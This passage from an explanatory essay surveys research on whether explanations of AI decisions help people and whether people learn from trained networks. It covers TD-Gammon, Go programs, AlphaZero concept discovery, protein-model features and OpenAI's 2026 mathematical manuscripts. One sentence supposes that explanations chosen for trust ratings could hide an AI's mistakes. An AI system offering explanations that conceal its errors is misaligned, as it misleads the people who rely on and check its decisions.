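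Some evidence supports this reply. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared highlighted features with examples of similar cases on two tasks, and only the examples improved people's overall performance on either task. The classifiers were simpler than most modern networks. A similar case can also be useful evidence itself, because it comes with a known answer that people can compare with the AI's. But across all the studies he combined, Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on features, examples or changes to the input.

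Bansal and colleagues tested the reply by replacing the AI's highlighting with passages that one of the researchers chose. People liked these expert explanations better. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help as useful with the expert explanations, against 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence. But their accuracy was not significantly better than with the automatic explanations.

These expert explanations were better written but not more faithful, because a person chose them without examining how the AI had reached its answer. For the logic questions, the researchers also wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same style as the one for the right option, so readers could not use the quality of the writing to tell a correct answer from a mistake. An explanation can help a reader catch a wrong answer only if it looks different to them from the explanation of a right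 one.

Fidelity alone does not guarantee this either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's actual numbers, so the explanation was faithful, but it did not help them catch the mistake about the bathrooms. Drawing their attention to the unusual flat did. The wolf classifier's explanations were only approximate, but they worked because they highlighted the snow. Both results depended on whether people noticed something they already knew enough to find suspicious.

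Clearer explanations might also increase trust without improving decisions. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could have no effect or lower it. An AI company that judged its explanations by trust ratings would learn which ones people liked, and might choose one that hid the AI's mistakes.

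The experiments have other limits that could make explanations look less useful than they are. Many participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the task. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent about 17 seconds on each review and about 13 minutes on the whole experiment. They also learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could judge the AI by its record without an explanation. A doctor, by contrast, may work with the same program for years, learn which of its explanations to doubt, and wait months to find out whether a decision was correct.

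Short experiments could also make explanations look better than they are. Participants were told to pay attention, and some earned more for correct answers. At work, people may stop reading explanations after the first few weeks, or glance at them only to confirm a decision they have already made.

The main limitation of these experiments is that most tested whether explanations help with individual decisions, whereas Craven wanted people to examine a model before relying on it. The Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma pattern by examining a model in this way, with plenty of time and a good knowledge of how hospitals work. To test this use fairly, researchers could give specialists models from their own field, some with hidden faults, and ask which ones they would put into service. They would then compare specialists who had explanations with those who had only test results. The study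 of wolves and huskies came closest to this, but its participants were students and its only model was deliberately bad, so it could not show whether explanations would also make people reject a good one.

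## What people have learned from trained networks, 1992 to 2026

Towell and Shavlik first made the transfer claim in 1991. A year later, backgammon players began to change their opening moves by copying the choices of a neural network that none of them could interpret. Researchers have since tested two other ways of learning from a program: reading a description of what it has learned, and searching inside a network for a concept that someone can teach.

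### Backgammon openings

The network was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes how it learned backgammon from the results of games against itself. The input is a board position, and the outputs estimate each side's chances of winning the normal stake or double. The program uses these estimates to calculate the position's equity, the number of points a player can expect to win. It chooses a move by comparing the equity of every position it could legally reach.

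Each weight changes a little after every move. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in w = α · (Y_next − Y_now) · ∂Y_now/∂w

where Y_now is the network's estimate for the current position, Y_next is its estimate one move later, and α is a small constant. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y_next. Nobody tells the network which moves experts would choose, so it can arrive at moves that experts would reject.

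*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a backgammon network with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, although its inputs gave only the number of checkers at each place. Tesauro gave later versions extra inputs designed to capture expert concepts. One of these versions lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

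The best-known change in human play concerned three opening rolls: 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting. The opponent will probably hit the lone checker and send it back to the start, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead favoured splitting, moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

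In 1992, Robertie published an analysis showing that splitting was better. It used a rollout, in which a program plays on from each candidate position several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. If single games have a standard deviation of σ points and the program plays *n* games from each position, the standard error of the difference is about

σ√(2/n)

For example, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points and 5,000 games for each move, the standard error of the difference between two moves would be 0.026 points. A real difference of 0.1 points would then be easy to distinguish from luck with the dice.

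A few top players tried splitting after Robertie's article and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

A rollout reduces the effect of luck, but TD-Gammon played both sides of these games, so a systematic mistake in its play could have favoured its own recommendation. Tesauro admits that its equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. He argues that these errors mostly cancel when the program compares similar positions, and that even rollouts by weaker programs had proved reliable in most ordinary positions. The tournament results are more independent, but he gives no figures for them, and strong players may have been the first to try the new move.

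In another case, experts learned a more general lesson from the network. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose to play half of the roll differently, moving two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Players had thought the 21 point was a better foothold on the opponent's side. A rollout scored the network's choice nearly a tenth of a point higher, and experts concluded that the 17 point was generally much more valuable than they had realised.

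People worked out that generalisation themselves by comparing the network's choice with their own and asking what might explain the difference. The opening plays needed even less interpretation, because every game starts from the same position. The three rolls are a fifth of the 15 possible opening rolls (doubles cannot start a game), so a player who memorised one new move for each would use those moves often.

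This method is much less useful later in the game. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, so a player can't memorise an answer for each, and simple rules have many exceptions. Tesauro notes that the 7 point is valuable early on, as a block and a landing place, but becomes a liability once the player has brought all the other checkers home. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, learned from studying dozens of TD-Gammon's games but still considered its positional judgment "far better than mine".

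### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a better test of whether people can learn more than a few fixed moves, because professional games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program built around neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals could then study games played by strong programs, and soon they could use such programs to analyse their own games.

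Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. For example, if the player's move gave a 46% chance of winning and the program's gave 50%, the player had lost four percentage points. They report that the comparison required the program to generate 58 billion counterfactual game patterns.

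After the arrival of superhuman programs, professionals made better decisions and more novel ones, meaning decisions that did not appear in the earlier record of professional play. Novel moves also became more useful. Scientific American reports that after 2016 and 2017, they contributed more on average to the quality of play than known moves did.

A rival explanation is that professionals had only memorised sequences from the programs, which would still be learning, but of the same limited kind as memorising a backgammon opening. Shin and colleagues tested this and concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement and was unlikely to explain the rise in novelty. However, a move that is new to the human record can still be one the player first saw on a computer, so novelty alone does not show that the player thought of it.

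The measure of quality is also a problem. A program graded the moves, so players who imitated programs would score better even in positions where the programs were wrong. Because the programs play better than people, this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Results of games between people would be a more independent test, but only if some players had learned from programs and others had not, and by the end of the period almost all of them had. Shin and colleagues therefore say only that AI "may have improved human decision-making".

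Go and backgammon therefore count against any version of the transfer claim that says people can't learn from a network they can't read. But both games are unusually favourable cases, because a program can generate as many examples as a player wants, the rules determine who has won, and professionals can spend years on the same problem. A biologist who wants to learn from a promoter network has none of these advantages and must wait for a laboratory test of each surprising answer.

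### Reading what a program has learned

Michie's ultra-strong criterion, published in 1988, requires that people perform better after studying a learned program in symbolic form. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested it directly in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using logic programs, which consist of if-then rules about how things are related.

Their main experiment gave people examples of a relation and tested whether they could recognise new ones. People could not work out the relation from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after reading the definition that a learning program called Metagol had produced from examples. Some relations are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated, and this is the kind of knowledge people would most like to get from a machine.

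In an earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues examined what makes such definitions hard to understand. The length and complexity of a program mattered, but so did whether its terms had meaningful names. Learning programs can invent an intermediate relation to shorten their rules. For example, a program might define a grandparent like this:

X is a grandparent of Y if p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)

A reader who doesn't recognise p as "is a parent of" must work out what it means before the rule is useful. Rules that refer to unnamed hidden units have the same problem.

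*Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, found that reading a correct program can also make people worse at a task. They taught people simple two-player games and gave some participants explanations based on a strategy a program had learned. They also proposed a "cognitive window" with limits on how complicated a learned program can be for people to absorb and how much mental work it can take to follow.

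Explanations inside the window helped people play significantly better than those who learned by themselves, but explanations outside it made people play significantly worse, even though the explanations were correct. These people may have spent their effort trying to follow a procedure that was too demanding instead of looking for one of their own.

The two studies show that Michie's criterion can be met, but neither involved a neural network. Their programs learned rules directly, so there was no opaque model to translate into rules. The results still suggest that biologists might have been able to apply MofN's nine promoter rules, but not SUBSET's hundreds.

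### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere tried to extract knowledge from it that people did not already have. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

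They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, as researchers do with language models. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so each search provides both a line of play that it judged best and inferior lines that it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* for which

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the list of activations for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ is the list for a corresponding position in a rejected one. The direction therefore represents something present in the better plan and missing, or weaker, in the worse one. They favoured directions that depended on as few activations as possible, since a direction that drew on everything would be less likely to represent one idea.

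This procedure can produce meaningless directions, as well as directions that represent ideas every chess player knows. To filter out the meaningless ones, the researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not choose the right moves in positions involving it. They trained this network on some of those positions, tested it on others, and dropped the concept if the network did not improve. To filter out familiar ideas, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

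Four grandmasters then took part in a study. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, including the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four scored higher on the last set than on the first.

Schut and colleagues did not name the concepts or describe them in words, so the grandmasters had to infer what the examples had in common, much as backgammon experts had when they studied TD-Gammon's choices. The backgammon experts had learned from whatever positions came up, but the researchers used the network's activations to group positions that shared something new and learnable.

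The study shows that the approach is possible, but not how well it works. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse on the second set, all four would still improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters who saw an equal number of AlphaZero's best moves, chosen without using its activations, might have improved just as much. That comparison would show whether interpreting the network helped players more than watching it play.

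A grandmaster could score well by learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose without understanding why it is good. Given AlphaZero's strength, the move was probably good anyway. But the study did not test whether the players won more games afterwards or still remembered the concepts months later.

### Annotations that a protein network supplied

In science, researchers can check a concept extracted from a network against evidence other than the network's own choices. Elana Simon and James Zou did this in *InterPLM* (2025) for ESM-2, a network trained on the amino-acid sequences of a vast number of proteins. They extracted features from its activations with the method that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude.

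Researchers compared features extracted from ESM-2 with public databases in which biologists record the parts of a protein that bind to other molecules or form a known structure. Thousands of features matched biological concepts, while individual units in the network matched them much less well. ESM-2 had learned only to predict missing amino acids, without being given the databases' labels.

Mismatches between the features and the databases could be more informative. Suppose a feature is active almost only at places biologists have labelled as one kind of binding site, but is also strongly active on a protein with no such label. Either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. Simon and Zou found that the features could accurately identify missing labels, which biologists can confirm by other means.

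This discovery was modest because people learned a new fact about a particular protein, but it involved a concept they had already named. Simon and Zou also found features that respond consistently across distantly related protein families and don't match any existing label. Some of these may represent biology that nobody has described, but their regular activation doesn't explain what the proteins do. To learn from these features, biologists would need to propose what they mean and test those proposals in the laboratory.

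Tesauro had seen the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. When he examined the weights of his early backgammon network, he found orderly patterns that roughly resembled features a human designer might have chosen. But the changes in expert play that he reports came from the network's moves, which players could test, not from those patterns.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof seems to avoid the problem of transfer, since it is already a chain of explicit reasons that people can read and reuse. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased language model had largely written. They contained claimed solutions to, or progress on, many well-known problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the model had attempted about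 4,000 problems and used, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

OpenAI supplied formal versions of some proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's own estimate that roughly 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. The figure was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

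Errors soon appeared in the rest. Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

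Lean can rule out errors of this kind in the proofs it checks, but the statement entered into Lean may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the formal version leaves this condition out. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission.

Such mistakes are common even when people write the formal statements carefully. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalised and reviewed 50 statements, then used AI models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the formalisations. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Mathematicians who use Lean still have to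 check the formal statement, but this is far less work than checking a long proof.

### A true theorem with a wrong proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the written argument can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem: if

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

then p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof, which claimed that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the program used it to produce a valid proof. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem is true, but anyone who took this as approval of the written proof would have learned a false factorisation.

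The same paper examines OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced in September that a smooth flow could develop infinite values in a finite time, and published a Lean version of the proof with its paper. In one lemma, the written argument controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result reaches its bound in a different way that requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version uses a different bound and a substantively different argument.

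Bastounis and colleagues do not say the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can rely on the Lean version for the result once they have checked its statement, but to learn the method from the paper, they still have to check the paper's argument themselves.

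Proofs written by these models do contain mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program found a nontrivial error in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that experts confirmed the errors. The main conclusions held after correction, which is reassuring for the trust claim. The errors matter more for transfer, because a student reading the original text would have studied steps that did not work.

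### What mathematicians can use

Understanding has lagged well behind verification. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article that Information Age republished as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. A Lean proof would not help him much, because it typically breaks an argument into many small steps without explaining the reasons for them.

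Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing in the manuscripts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he had seen cited other people's work better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and thought only seven were notable, and just one had a formal proof.

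Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Knowing which ones they were would help a mathematician decide where to look for a new method, even without a record of how the model approached them.

One early attempt to extract ideas from the manuscripts suggests that people will be able to use some of them. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to read the papers in 38 of the 372 families and identify lemmas and techniques that might be useful elsewhere. One family shows that computers could in principle multiply large matrices with fewer operations than anyone had proved possible, but the proof does not give an algorithm for doing so.

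The proof in another family shows that certain simple circuits need very many components to compute a particular function. Xie took a lemma from that proof and reports using it to obtain a result about deeper circuits, which the original manuscript had not covered. If this result holds up, a person will have applied an idea from a network's output to a new problem, which is difficult according to the transfer claim. The evidence is preliminary because Xie has reserved the proof for a separate paper. The survey relied on AI to find the ideas and judge whether they were new, and Xie ran none of the Lean proofs. Its records list the main result as formalised in only 19 of the 38 families, two of them after a partial inspection, although these families cover some of the most prominent problems.

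Nobody outside OpenAI has yet reviewed the whole collection. At the time of Xie's survey, the repository's catalogue of formal proofs still listed their review status as "unchecked". An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release said that publication was the start of a process and that people still needed time to understand the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that it had not endorsed them.

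On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental particles, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't learn from the proof until the committee releases it.
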